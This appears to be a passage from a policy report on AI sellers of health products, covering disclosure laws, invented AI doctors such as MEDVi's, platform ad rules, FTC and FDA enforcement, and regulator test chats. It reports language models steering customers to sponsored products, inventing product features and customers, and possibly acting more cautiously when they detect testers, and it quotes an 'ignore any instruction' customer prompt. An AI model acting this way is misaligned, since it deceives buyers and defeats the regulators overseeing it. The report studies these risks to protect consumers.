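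Disclaimers had no consistent effect on whether participants said they would seek a second opinion. The share who said they would ranged from 50% to 89% for answers with a disclaimer, and was at least 74% for three of the answers without one. The 89% was for an answer that told someone with heartburn to ignore it because heartburn is never dangerous. Three-quarters of participants judged that advice inaccurate, so it probably worried them more than the disclaimer did.

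The survey doesn't show how much effect a disclaimer has. Six of the seven answers with a disclaimer were accurate, compared with four of the eight without one, so the disclaimer's effect can't be separated from the effect of better advice. The disclaimers' wording also varied, and Denecke and Gabarron judged the answers' accuracy without asking a clinician. They suggest replacing general disclaimers with warnings about the particular symptom and a next step, such as calling an ambulance. Under the FTC's rule, an AI seller may already have a similar duty to warn a customer about the specific drug she says she takes.

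### Telling customers that the seller is software

American states have written most of the country's rules on disclosing AI to consumers. The table lists five that could affect health sellers.

| Rule | In force | What it requires | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| California bot law | 2019 | Disclosure when a bot knowingly deceives someone to make a sale | Bots whose operators do not mean to deceive |
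| Utah consumer rule | Current form since 2025 | Disclosure of generative AI when a customer clearly asks | Customers who don't ask, in most sales |
| Utah mental health chatbot law | May 7, 2025 | Labels on advertisements, and limits on using what people type to advertise to them | Chatbots that don't resemble therapy |
| California AB 489 | January 1, 2026 | No suggestion that a licensed human clinician is giving an AI's advice | Whether the advice is true |
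| New York synthetic performer law | June 9, 2026 | Disclosure of AI-generated people in advertisements | Audio, text chats and likenesses of real people |

MultiState's *States Have AI Chatbots in Their Crosshairs* reports that a 2025 amendment extended Utah's consumer disclosure rule to any supplier that uses generative AI with a consumer in connection with a transaction. The supplier must disclose its use of AI only if the customer makes a "clear and unambiguous request", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation* (2025). A supplement company that sells through AI therefore doesn't have to disclose this until a customer asks. Members of regulated occupations, such as doctors, must disclose high-risk uses of AI without being asked.

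Even timely disclosure may not protect her much. In the British experiment on political persuasion described earlier, telling people they were talking with an AI did not make it less persuasive. The "Sponsored" label on eBooks also left most of the chatbot's influence in place.

Utah's law on mental health chatbots, *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025), goes further. A company may not use what a person types to choose which product to advertise to them or to customize the pitch. It also may not use that input to decide whether to show an advertisement, unless the advertisement is for the chatbot itself. The state can fine a company up to $2,500 for each violation.

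Of the five rules, this one comes closest to addressing the concerns of critics of adaptive selling, because it limits how sellers can use what customers tell them about their distress. It covers only chatbots that hold therapist-like conversations and that people would reasonably expect to help with a mental health condition. A chatbot that offers to treat anxiety would probably qualify, but one selling weight-loss drugs probably would not, even if customers told it about their shame. Utah's House voted 68–1 in 2026 for a separate bill on companion chatbots, but the Senate did not pass it, according to ungovr, a site that tracks AI legislation.

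### Invented doctors and customers

In July 2026 the New York Times found hundreds of AI-generated doctors, healers and wellness influencers promoting supplements to Americans on social media, according to MediaPost's *As Fake AI Influencers Grow, NAD Takes Notice* (2026). Some had counterfeit credentials and staged offices, McEvoy reports in *The Council for Responsible Nutrition Responds to NYT's AI Wellness Influencer Investigation*. One customer bought a moringa supplement after seeing Facebook advertising. The product was later involved in a contamination case, and federal agencies linked it to several salmonella illnesses.

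The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) prohibits AI systems from using terms that falsely imply a health care license. It applies to anyone who develops or deploys an AI system, and covers both the system's advertising and what it does in use. Each use of a prohibited term is a separate violation, so if an AI seller introduced itself as "Dr. Anna" in 1,000 chats, those introductions might count as 1,000 violations. The prohibition covers a "term, letter, or phrase", so it is less clear whether it applies to an avatar that wears a white coat but uses no title.

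The boards that license health professionals enforce the law. According to the California Board of Psychology's *Legislative Advisory*, the board may examine telehealth platforms and chatbots, among other things, and its responses can include cease-and-desist letters, citations and formal discipline. Discipline has little effect on a supplement company that holds no licence, but a board can also ask a court for an injunction.

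Under the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8420-A* (2025), advertisers must conspicuously disclose any AI-generated performer they know is in their advertisement or pay $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. Croke Fairchild's *New York's Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026) notes that the law does not define a violation. A company with 5,000 unlabelled ad variants could therefore face one penalty or thousands.

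Consumers cannot sue under New York's AI disclosure law, but the state attorney general's office is already receiving complaints, according to Net Influencer's *New York AI Disclosure Law Draws First Complaints*. California's legislature passed a similar bill on August 31, 2026. The California bill covers only "prominent" uses of synthetic performers, according to Greenspoon Marder's *New York Started It, California Looks to Be Next*.

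The New York definition excludes fake versions of recognizable people, although Net Influencer describes the law as covering digital media that look like real people. Cases like that of Emily Schuman, a lifestyle blogger, therefore fall under other laws. An Instagram advertisement showed a fake version of her holding a vial of weight-loss medicine for a telehealth company she had never dealt with. Meta took weeks to remove it after she and her manager complained, according to SmarterArticles' *Deepfakes Did Not Steal Your Face* (2026), which draws on a Guardian report. State attorneys general have also written to Meta about weight-loss advertising.

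The National Advertising Division (NAD), the advertising industry's self-regulatory body, is stricter than New York about invented customers. It reviews the truth of national advertising, and companies comply with its decisions voluntarily. In August 2026, one of its vice presidents said that an avatar "by its very nature cannot have used a product", MediaPost reports. NAD attorney Protzmann (2026) had already explained in *Digital Replicas, Synthetic Performers, and Advertising Law* that if an advertisement falsely implies that a real person tried the product and liked it, adding "AI-generated" does not correct that implication.

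At the federal level, the FTC prohibits fabricated consumer testimonials outright, with much larger penalties than New York's, according to Croke Fairchild. The FTC's endorsement guides also apply to virtual influencers, according to Chambers' *Advertising and Marketing 2025* (2025). An AI seller that tells a customer "I take this every night" is therefore making a false claim, whether or not the company labels it as AI. The same applies when a model invents satisfied users, as in the supplement example described earlier.

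Forbidding a misleading statement protects buyers better in principle than labeling it, because the protection doesn't depend on customers noticing the label. This approach has limited reach, though, because national brands have reasons to cooperate with the National Advertising Division (NAD), while sellers who use fake doctors are unlikely to volunteer.

### What the platforms allow

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT on February 9, 2026. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the advertisements could not appear near discussion of health, mental health or politics. In April the company ended its default block on advertisements near medical advice, and in July it clarified which health categories it would consider.

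The OpenAI policy of November 20, 2026 lists nine health categories that the company may approve case by case for American advertisers. These include dietary supplements, medical tests, wearable devices, dental services and health insurance. Prescription drugs are not on the list. The policy also prohibits advertisements for unapproved medical products, which should exclude compounded drugs, and for health products that "prey on body image, distress, or vulnerable conditions". Outside the United States, OpenAI generally prohibits medical advertising.

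OpenAI's rule for supplements is rough. It bars those with unsupported health claims "outside major retail channels" but may allow those that large retailers widely sell. Checking whether large retailers sell a supplement is easier than checking a clinical trial, but it doesn't show that the supplement works.

A separate OpenAI rule limits where approved advertisements may appear. It excludes conversations about a sensitive health condition affecting the user, a relative or a close friend, and those that show grief, loneliness or serious financial hardship. A passing reference does not necessarily exclude a conversation. A supplement advertisement could therefore appear when someone compares brands of magnesium, but should not appear when someone describes months of insomnia after a bereavement. A chat in which a tired woman asks which blood test to buy is harder to classify.

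Advertisements are already common next to health-related shopping questions in ChatGPT. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* describes a test by SE Ranking, which sells ad-tracking software, of 50,006 commercial prompts collected in July 2026. ChatGPT showed an advertisement on 28.7% of the healthcare prompts, compared with 25.9% across all categories. In a separate test with different prompts, Google's AI Mode showed one on 2.6% of healthcare prompts. The ChatGPT test did not include personal health conversations, so it can't show whether OpenAI's placement rule works.

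OpenAI uses mostly automated systems to review advertisers, advertisements and the pages they link to, and sends some cases to human reviewers. It also investigates user reports. It publishes no figures on how many prohibited health advertisements get through. The placement rules don't fully resolve Senator Markey's question about whether a crisis could shape later advertisements, because they govern where an advertisement appears, and OpenAI has said it also matches advertisements to past chats.

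Meta and Google rely more on checking the seller and limiting the data. Both have long required online pharmacies and telehealth companies to be certified, often by a private firm called LegitScript, before advertising prescription drugs. A certified telehealth company can therefore promote weight-loss drugs on Instagram, though ChatGPT's list has no category for them. Certification applies to the company, so one certificate can cover thousands of AI-written variants of an advertisement. Google has long barred advertisers from targeting people by health condition. Meta limits health data and has long prohibited advertisements that imply knowledge of a viewer's medical condition.

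Platform rules do little to protect buyers who are talking to a company's own AI seller. OpenAI mainly promises to keep advertisements visibly separate from ChatGPT's answers and to stop them from influencing those answers. On a telehealth company's website, the chatbot's answer is the advertisement, so the two can't be separated. Protecting customers there means limiting what the chatbot may claim.

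OpenAI's policy bars advertisements from linking directly to a chat but allows an advertiser's website to offer one. OpenAI can review the website before approving the advertisement, but it can't review in advance the conversations visitors will have there.

### What customers can do for themselves

Customers can sometimes undo steering with a single sentence. In their repeat of the sponsored flight experiment, Maier and colleagues tried four short additions to the customer's message. The table shows how often the models still recommended the sponsored flight.

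| What the customer added | Ten open-weight models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Ignore any instruction to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

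The customer's request also reduced sponsored recommendations more than a change to the company's own instructions did. When Maier and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to serve only the customer, it still recommended the sponsored flight 26% of the time, down from 45%. It never recommended that flight when the customer asked for the table.

The successful request combined a neutral table with an instruction to choose the cheapest acceptable flight, so the experiment doesn't show how much the table helped on its own. The instruction to ignore sponsors worked nearly as well without mentioning price, which suggests price wasn't the whole explanation. Asking the model to play an independent adviser worked worst, and two of the open-weight models hardly changed.

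The models in the flight test could see each flight's price, departure time and number of stops. A table of sleep supplements would need to show whether each one works, which is unknown for many products. The models in the flight test were also following instructions and had no sales training. The models that Liang and colleagues trained on customer satisfaction often claimed that a product had a feature when the product data was blank. A customer who asked a tuned AI seller for a neutral table might get the same false claims as in the pitch.

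The defence may fail for people in the most trouble. In the payday loan test, the models promoted the lenders to nearly every distressed user, and Maier and colleagues argue that such a person is in no position to shop around. They didn't try the prompt's four requests in that test, so the concern is a reasonable guess about behaviour, not a measured failure. The same concern applies to someone who has just found a lump and is talking to a company that sells scans.

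Information that customers reveal can also make steering worse. Maier and colleagues varied the customer's wealth and the site's commission in 1,200 trials with GPT-3.5. The model recommended the sponsored flight to 10–15% of customers with $500 and 88–93% of those with $200,000, while the commission hardly mattered. Travellers can keep their wealth private, but people buying medicine online often have to describe their weight, illnesses and other drugs so that a clinician can prescribe safely. The company may have this information before the sales conversation begins.

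Maier and colleagues recommend teaching people to ask for comparisons, which would cost far less than retraining every chatbot. It would help only customers who remember to ask and whose AI seller has accurate information to compare.

In the experiments, people were best protected when they could see what the seller would prefer to hide. Asking for a comparison removed most steering, and showing people a chatbot's instructions roughly halved its political influence. "Sponsored" and "AI" labels, the easiest for sellers to add, had little effect. New York's law and OpenAI's health categories are only months old, and their effect on buyers is still unproven. OpenAI could test its categories by publishing how often independent reviewers find prohibited health advertisements, or permitted ones in conversations where they should not appear.

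## Whether enforcers can find and stop unlawful selling

Labels and platform rules leave many misleading claims in place, so buyers also depend on agencies that act after an advertisement has run. The FTC and the FDA can usually make a company they have identified drop a particular claim, but that can take years, and few sellers in recent cases have paid much.

### The FTC's cases

The FTC's leading case on evidence for disease claims concerned POM Wonderful, which had advertised its pomegranate juice and supplements as treating or preventing heart disease, prostate cancer and erectile dysfunction. The FTC filed a complaint in 2010, and in 2013 the commissioners found dozens of the advertisements misleading because the company's studies did not support them. In *POM Wonderful v. FTC* (2015), a federal appeals court upheld nearly all of that decision. The judges agreed that a company needs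 at least one randomized trial to support a disease claim, but they did not let the agency require two. The order restricted POM's future claims but imposed no fine, so the company kept any money it had made from the advertisements.

The case over Prevagen, a supplement sold as a memory aid, has taken much longer. The advocacy group Truth in Advertising complained to the FTC in 2015, according to its *NCPW 2025*. The FTC and New York's attorney general sued the manufacturer, Quincy Bioscience, in January 2017. By then Prevagen's sales had passed $165 million, according to MedShadow's *The Regulatory Loopholes Behind Prevagen’s Rise*. The lawsuit alleged that the study behind the advertisements had found Prevagen no better than a placebo on any measure of cognitive function. Quincy relied on later analyses of the same data, whose results its critics called false positives.

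The government then needed almost eight years to get an order. A district court dismissed the complaint, and an appeals court revived it in February 2019, according to Quincy Bioscience's appeal brief (2025). Mintz's *Cognitive Dissonance* (2026) describes the 12-day trial that followed, in which the jury found that none of eight statements about memory and thinking had scientific support, but that only two were materially misleading. The judge still barred all eight nationwide, in an injunction that CSPI, a consumer group, dates to December 6, 2024. Quincy appealed, and in February 2026 three judges heard arguments on whether the order needed a finding that each statement was materially misleading and whether a nationwide ban was too broad, according to Mintz's *Cognitive Dissonance II* (2026). They do not appear to have ruled yet.

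Quincy removed its memory claims for Prevagen after the injunction, but CVS and Walgreens still sell the supplement because the order covers only the claims. The lawsuit did not help people who bought Prevagen because of those claims between 2017 and 2024. It also depended on eight fixed statements. A seller with a language model can replace eight statements in an afternoon and have sales figures for the new ones within days.

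The FTC also lost its easiest way to get refunds for consumers. For decades it had asked federal courts to order them under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), a case about payday loans, the Supreme Court unanimously held that this section allows injunctions but not refunds, and overturned a $1.27 billion award. The agency can still seek money from a company that breaks a specific FTC rule. Otherwise it must first win an administrative order, then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. The *AMG* ruling is almost certainly why a court dismissed the FTC's claims for money in the Prevagen case, a dismissal reported in a headline carried by HBW Insight's *FTC's Prevagen Complaint Revived*.

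The FTC still gets refunds for some consumers. In December 2025 it announced $27.6 million in refunds to customers of companies that had advertised "free" CBD and keto products and then billed many people without their consent. Specific federal laws cover unauthorized billing. Refunds are harder to get from a company that bills honestly for a supplement that doesn't work. The FTC has tried to make up for this by sending companies formal notice that unsupported health claims are illegal, which lets it seek civil penalties if they later make such claims.

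NextMed, a telehealth seller of weight-loss programmes, settled FTC allegations in July 2025 that it hid costs, used fake testimonials, and made claims about its clients' weight loss that it could not support. The company and its two principals had to pay $150,000. Kelley Drye's *The FTC Takes a ShOt at Telehealth Program* notes that this was the first case under the current FTC chair, Andrew Ferguson, to include a count on health or weight-loss claims.

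No public FTC case seems to concern what an AI seller told a customer about a medical product. The closest since 2025 is against TruHeight, which sold supplements it claimed made children and teenagers taller. In April 2026 the FTC alleged that the company had no adequate evidence for this claim, that its employees had written several thousand five-star reviews, and that bots ran fake profiles that posted software-generated comments on its Facebook and Instagram pages. TruHeight had been selling the supplements since at least 2020. The settlement set a $4 million judgment but suspended part of it because the company and its owners couldn't pay, and the final order required $750,000.

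Enforcers often collect only part of a large judgment. The FTC won a judgment of more than $38.1 million against supplement sellers in the United States and Canada who had allegedly fabricated testimonials from doctors. In *FTC Offers Pain Relief to Consumers of Fraudulent Supplements*, Frankfurt Kurnit expected the agency to collect much less.

FTC staff also asked HeHealth about the evidence for an app it had advertised as using AI to detect sexually transmitted infections, and in 2024 the company agreed to withdraw the app. Frankfurt Kurnit's *AI Powered Detection App Gets FTC Scrutiny* reports that HeHealth also agreed to remove its claims, refund unfulfilled purchases and delete customers' data. The inquiry ended without a lawsuit, which suggests that a small company may back down quickly when the FTC questions its claims.

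Larger sellers contest enforcement. In July 2026 the FTC sued Hims & Hers, alleging that it had illegally shared patients' health data with advertisers and misled customers about billing. The company called the claims "baseless" (Hughes, 2026, *FTC sues Hims & Hers over alleged privacy violations, deceptive billing practices*). Privacy and billing cases may be easier to prove than cases about health claims, because the evidence is in the company's own records and scientists don't have to agree on what it shows.

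The FTC also sometimes has to take further legal action against a company already under an order. *Consumer Protection Download* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Wiley, reports that the agency sued a supplement company in June 2026 over its health claims and for violating an earlier order, and nine days later asked a court to hold some of the defendants in contempt.

### The FDA's letters

By the early 2020s, the FDA's drug promotion office was sending only a handful of letters a year about misleading advertising, down from more than a hundred a year in the late 1990s, so the FDA's comparison of its recent campaign with the preceding decade is easy to believe. But most of the campaign's thousands of letters were probably form notices, which are much less specific than posted warning letters. A posted warning letter names the company, quotes its claims, and states which law they break,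 and the FDA puts it on its website for customers and investors to read.

| Posted | Recipients | Type of letter | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 16, 2025 | Online sellers of compounded weight-loss drugs | Warning letter | More than 55 |
| March 3, 2026 | Telehealth companies | Warning letter | 30 |
| April to June 2026 | Makers of approved drugs | Untitled letter | 10 |
| June 16, 2026 | Telehealth companies | Warning letter | 25 |

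The September figure comes from Spencer Fane's *FDA and Novo Nordisk Warn of GLP-1 Telehealth Compounding Take Down* (2026). McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA takes aim at misleading online claims for compounded GLP-1 drugs* (2026) gives "more than 40" for late 2025, perhaps because it counts only some of the recipients. With either figure, the three batches total roughly 100 warning letters in nine months, a small fraction of the thousands.

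Covington's *FDA Advertising and Promotion Enforcement Activities Update* (2026) lists ten untitled letters that the FDA's drug promotion office sent in one quarter to manufacturers including Pfizer, Bayer and Alnylam. The office posted no warning letters that quarter. Ten letters a quarter would be about 40 a year, far more than in the early 2020s but well below the late 1990s.

The letters to telehealth companies mostly object to the same few claims. Foley & Lardner quote "Generic Zepbound" and "This FDA-approved treatment promotes safe, effective weight loss" from the March batch. Bloomberg Law's *FDA Warns Companies Over Misleading Claims of GLP-1 Copycats* (2026) reports that three months later the FDA was still finding companies that described compounded drugs as clinically studied or said they came from an "FDA-approved pharmacy". The later letters show that the earlier ones did not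 stop such claims across the market, but they don't show whether the companies that had already received letters changed their websites.

In February 2026 the law firm Spencer Fane reported that the September letters had felt like "compliance theater" and that most sellers had gone on advertising and compounding. This is the best available account of what recipients did, but it is a lawyer's impression, and nobody has published a count of how many recipients removed the claims. A researcher could make such a count from archived copies of the websites, because each letter lists the wording the FDA objected to.

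A threat of legal action had a quicker effect than a letter. In early 2026 Hims & Hers launched a compounded pill that copied Wegovy. The FDA threatened legal action, and the health department's general counsel said he would refer the company to the Justice Department. Hims & Hers withdrew the pill, probably because of that pressure, according to FDA Law Blog's *The Government’s Warning Shot?* (2026). In ARY News' *US could take action including fines against Hims*, one lawyer said the withdrawal might leave prosecutors without a case. Another thought the company's compounded injections would be harder to attack, because compounders can more easily argue that the varied doses are legal.

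The FDA also works slowly compared with a company that tests advertisements daily. Its letter to a Texas telehealth company, *Viv Health, Inc. dba VIV RX* (2026), is dated February 20 and describes a website that staff had read in December. Unless the company changed its claims, they stayed online for seven to twelve weeks after the FDA first saw them.

### MEDVi

MEDVi, a telehealth seller in Los Angeles, shows how much misleading advertising a tiny company can now produce. Matthew Gallagher founded it and built it with AI tools including ChatGPT, Claude and Midjourney. He and his brother were its only full-time employees, and other companies supplied the clinicians, pharmacies and shipping. Revenue was $401 million in 2025 and on course for $1.8 billion in 2026, according to EMARKETER's *Fake doctor ads ignite firestorm for GLP-1 marketer* (2026).

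In May 2025 the technology site Futurism reported that MEDVi's website showed AI-generated patients, along with before-and-after photographs made by using software to put new faces on old pictures of other people. MEDVi's website also listed a doctor who said he had nothing to do with the company. That September the National Consumers League (2025) named MEDVi among several telehealth sellers in a petition asking the FTC to act against deceptive advertising of compounded drugs.

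The advertising on social media was worse. *The New York Times spotlighted MEDVi* (Buntz, 2026) reports that a search of Meta's public Ad Library for the company's name on April 3, 2026 found more than 5,000 active advertisements. Many ran under the names of apparently invented doctors, including "Professor Albust Dongledore", and several of these doctors recited identical scripts. One page for a supposed physician gave an address in Montana that does not seem to exist.

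Gallagher told Business Insider that "maybe 30%" of the advertising came from affiliates, and that the company's policy was to disclose AI doctors or not use them. After Business Insider asked about the profiles, the number of active advertisements fell to roughly 2,800.

The FDA had already written to MEDVi on February 20, in the same batch as the Viv Health letter. It objected to pictures on a website at medvi.io of bottles with MEDVi's name on them, which suggested that MEDVi made the drugs, and to claims such as "Same active ingredient as Wegovy", which suggested that the FDA had evaluated the drugs. The agency did not cite invented doctors as a violation, but it warned that its list was incomplete and that it could seize products or go to court.

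MEDVi replied publicly in April, after the New York Times profiled it. Gallagher said that the company had "never received a letter from the FDA", and that the letter concerned outdated wording on an affiliate's website, which the affiliate had since removed. However, the FDA addressed the letter to MEDVi, LLC. *AI-Powered Drug Marketer Medvi Responds After Allegations About Fake Doctors and Patients*, by Harrison Dupré, also reports that the company's main site displayed the same kind of bottles in December. They disappeared from its homepage after the letter, but another page on that site still showed them in April. One was labelled as tirzepatide tablets, and there is no evidence that this form of the drug causes weight loss.

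The FDA's letter therefore had some effect, at least on the homepage. But it came nine months after the first press report, and the company's revenue more than quadrupled over roughly the same period, if the 2026 projection is right. Questions from journalists seem to have led to the removal of more advertisements in a few days than the letter had in six weeks.

Keeler (2026), in *The MEDVi Files*, counted five lawsuits connected with the company in early April 2026, all of them private:

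- In *Siuksta*, a man sued over unsolicited text messages. MEDVi never responded, and he dropped the case.
- *Starling* also concerns text messages. MEDVi has answered the complaint and denies sending unlawful ones.
- *James*, filed in March 2026, accuses MEDVi of paying affiliates who sent spam with false sender details. It seeks $1,000 an email for at least 100,000 people, so the claim could exceed $100 million.
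- In *Day*, a customer who bought tirzepatide tablets through MEDVi is suing the supplier of its medical network and a pharmacy, but not MEDVi itself. The defendants have asked the court to dismiss the case and argue that compounding is legal, according to Fierce Healthcare's *White-label telehealth provider, pharmacy sued over 'snake oil' compounded oral GLP-1*.
- *The Offer* is a dispute over about $1.06 million in unpaid commission. A judge has let the affiliate, a Canadian company, secure the debt against the assets of both MEDVi and Gallagher.

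The last case shows the most about how the selling worked. The affiliate says it brought MEDVi tens of millions of dollars in revenue a month, and the contract required MEDVi to put tracking code on its pages so that both sides could see which customers had paid. A company with such detailed records will find it hard to argue that it didn't know where its customers came from.

### States and rival companies

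State attorneys general have pursued sellers directly and pressed platforms to do more. In November 2025 Alabama's attorney general obtained a temporary restraining order in a case about research-grade weight-loss materials, one of several state actions described in Stevens & Lee's *GLP-1 Weight Loss Drug Enforcement in 2025*. That December, 35 attorneys general from both parties wrote to Meta to complain that it let companies advertise weight-loss products with deceptive AI-generated before-and-after photographs. Meta can remove thousands of advertisements at once, so persuading it to act could do more than writing to each seller. But the letter doesn't bind Meta, and four months later Buntz found MEDVi's advertisements there. Removing advertisements could also reduce Meta's revenue. Buntz cites a Reuters report that Meta had projected a tenth of its 2024 revenue would come from advertisements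 for scams and banned goods.

Drug companies with approved products have the strongest motive to pursue compounders, and the courts have given them mixed results. Tushnet (2026), in *compounding pharmacies lose a round with Lilly on personalized medicine*, reports that in April 2026 a federal judge in California let Eli Lilly go ahead with false advertising claims against Mochi Health, a telehealth company. An earlier version of Lilly's case had failed. SDNY Blog's *Judge Carter Dismisses Novo Nordisk’s False Advertising Claims* reports that in July a New York judge dismissed Novo Nordisk's suit against Zealthy, another telehealth company. Zealthy's site had used the phrase "FDA-approved medications" in a sentence about clinicians prescribing either Wegovy or plain semaglutide, and the judge thought such statements could be read as accurate.

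That ruling applied a different law from the one the FDA enforces, so it doesn't decide whether the agency's letters are right. But it suggests that a company might beat the FDA in court over wording of this kind, which would weaken the threat behind the letters. The trade has survived so far. *‘Selling and marketing snake oil’* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) reports that speakers at a health industry conference were still debating it in November 2026, with supporters arguing that compounding lowers prices and widens access.

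### What a false claim earns and what it costs

We can use the magnesium company from the earlier example to compare the profit from a false claim with the penalty. Its accurate advertisement persuaded 2.0% of viewers to buy, and its false one persuaded 2.4%. If the company shows the advertisement to a million people a month and makes $25 on each sale, the false version brings in 4,000 extra sales and $100,000 of extra profit a month, or $1.2 million a year.

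Suppose also that a regulator has a 5% chance of catching the company at the end of that year. For a seller that cares only about money, the false claim is worth making as long as the extra profit exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught. Every figure here is invented except the two payments from the cases above.

| If the regulator catches the company | Cost to the company | Average cost at a 5% chance | Chance of being caught at which the claim stops paying |
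|---|---|---|---|
| Letter only, with $50,000 of legal work | $50,000 | $2,500 | None |
| Payment equal to NextMed's | $150,000 | $7,500 | None |
| Payment equal to TruHeight's | $750,000 | $37,500 | None |
| Repayment of the extra profit | $1.2 million | $60,000 | 100% |
| Fine of $5 million | $5 million | $250,000 | 24% |
| Fine of $24 million | $24 million | $1.2 million | 5% |

A letter would not deter this company even if it were certain to arrive, because the company keeps the first year's profit. Refunds alone would deter it only if the FTC caught every offender. NextMed's gains are not public, and its payment may have been a larger share of them, so the table doesn't show that its settlement was too small.

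A company already under an FTC order faces larger penalties, up to $53,088 per violation. At that maximum, about 450 violations would total $24 million, and a company that automatically generates advertisements could reach that number quickly if a court counted each variant separately. In 2007, Congress created a separate fine for manufacturers of approved drugs, of up to $250,000 for a first misleading consumer advertisement. That fine does not apply to telehealth companies that sell compounded drugs.

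Faster enforcement can partly substitute for harsher penalties. If the letter came after two weeks instead of a year, the false claim would have earned about $46,000, slightly less than the cost of the legal work. A regulator that found most violations within days could deter this company with letters alone.

Real companies risk more than fines. A listed company such as Hims & Hers could also damage its share price and its standing with advertising platforms, and the FTC named NextMed's principals personally. Private claims can be much larger than regulators' settlements, as in the *James* case. But some sellers cannot afford to pay a fine, and some can close and reopen under another name.

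Tuning complicates deterrence further because the company's software may select the false claim without any manager weighing the risk. The penalty then has to be large enough to make managers look for such claims. In this example, a filter that blocked the false advertisement would cost the company $1.2 million a year in lost profit, plus the cost of running the filter.

### Inspecting private chats

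Nearly all the evidence so far came from pages that anyone could open. FDA staff read telehealth companies' websites, and Buntz found MEDVi's invented doctors by searching for the company's name. Even that public record is temporary. In the United States, Meta's ad library shows most commercial ads only while they are running, but in the European Union it keeps them for a year.

There is no such library for conversations with an AI seller. If the AI tells a customer that a supplement will end her hot flushes, she may never learn that this was false, so she has no reason to complain. If she does complain, an investigator has only one conversation and can't tell whether the system makes the claim regularly or made it once by accident. The FTC can demand a company's records during an investigation, but it usually needs some reason to open one.

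Test purchases are the most direct way to detect unlawful selling. The Yale researchers described earlier learned a good deal about 49 weight-loss sites by applying with one invented patient. A regulator could do the same with software that plays many different customers. Suppose an AI seller misleads 2.6% of customers, the highest rate for the tuned Llama model in the main results of *Moloch's Bargain*. A regulator who ran one test chat would probably find nothing. Running 20 would give a 41% chance of finding at least one misleading conversation, and running about 115 would give a 95% chance. With a thousand chats, the regulator would find about 26 misleading ones and could estimate the true rate to within about one percentage point.

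Test customers would have to resemble real ones. In the courtroom experiments, stubborn jurors heard more invented claims than neutral jurors did, so a tester who agrees to everything might miss the worst behaviour. Testers should raise doubts, mention other drugs they take and sometimes sound distressed. Buying a prescription drug is harder to simulate, since some sites check identity documents or require a video visit.

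Companies might also learn to recognize the testers. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect an emissions test and run cleaner during it. An AI seller could do something similar without anyone intending it, if it learned during tuning to make bold claims only to people who seemed ready to buy. Testers who never complete a purchase might therefore see more careful claims. Regulators could reduce this problem by sometimes buying the product, and by comparing their own chats with a sample of customer transcripts that they order the company to hand over.

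AI could also help agencies review what companies post. When the FDA announced its campaign in September 2025, it said it was already using AI to find and review drug advertisements, though it does not seem to have published how many violations this found. Britain's Advertising Standards Authority, an industry-funded regulator, reported that its AI system processed 28 million online advertisements in 2024. That capacity would have been enough to catch 5,000 advertisements that used the same few scripts.

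The software would make mistakes. AI judges scoring the same 1,000 sponsored-flight replies disagreed widely, and judging whether a health claim misleads is harder than checking which flight a chatbot recommended. An agency would need people to read the flagged chats before it accused anyone. The software could still pick out the few dozen chats, from several thousand, that they should read first, and the agency could save those chats as evidence before the company next changed its AI seller.

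## Whether stricter rules would work and stand up in court

A stricter rule protects buyers only if it covers the company selling to them and survives a lawsuit. Reformers have mostly focused on television commercials for approved drugs, so most of their proposals are poorly suited to an AI seller of a compounded drug. Over the past fifty years, American courts have also limited how governments may restrict truthful advertising.

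### Ending adequate provision

The FDA's planned rule is further along than a ban. The agency listed it in July 2026 as "Transparency in Direct-to-Consumer Advertising", with publication due in December. On November 11 Zywicki described it as still in its early stages, and the FDA does not appear to have published a text by early December. Once it does, the public would have about 60 to 90 days to comment. Latham & Watkins expected the whole process to take a year or more and a free-speech lawsuit to follow, so commercials are unlikely to change before late 2027.

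Without adequate provision, a commercial would have to include the full brief summary, which runs to several pages for many drugs. An announcer reads about 150 words a minute, so even a 1,500-word summary would take ten minutes. Axios' *Trump plan could make drug ad safety warnings even longer* (2026) reports that the administration insists the change "does not constitute a ban". Most lawyers who have written about the change expect it to have the same effect as a ban.

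Judges will want to know why the FDA changed its position. Levy and Wasserstein quote advice from over a decade ago in which the agency told companies to concentrate on the most important risks and strongly discouraged copying the label's risk sections. That advice concerned print, but it applies even more to television, where viewers can't go back over a hard sentence. The FDA could avoid this problem by defining a short, plain summary for broadcast, which Latham & Watkins lists as an open question. Such a rule would be easier to defend, but it would change little, because commercials already state the major risks.

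The FDA's legal authority is also in dispute. Morgan (2026), writing for the Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market litigation group, argues in *Clear, Conspicuous, and Not Gonna Happen* that the rule would exceed the FDA's powers after *Loper Bright*. In that 2024 case the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. Section 502(n) offers some support to both sides. It requires a "brief summary" of side effects as FDA regulations specify, and the FDA itself created the adequate provision exception, so the agency can presumably withdraw it. But in 2007 Congress added a requirement that television commercials present their major statement clearly, which suggests that it expected commercials to carry a shorter account of the risks.

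The first Trump administration lost a similar case in 2019, when Judge Amit Mehta struck down a rule that would have required prices in television drug advertisements. He ruled that Congress had never given the health department that power, as Citeline's *After DTC Rule Tossed Out In Court, Attention Turns (Again) To Congress* reports. The FDA's position is better this time because the statute mentions side effects but not prices.

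DTC Perspectives (2026), a trade publication for drug marketers, predicts that adequate provision will survive, partly because it dates from 1969 and partly because the government has openly said it wants the commercials gone. It also reports that Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, told an industry conference in April 2026 that branded advertisements were safe, citing the First Amendment.

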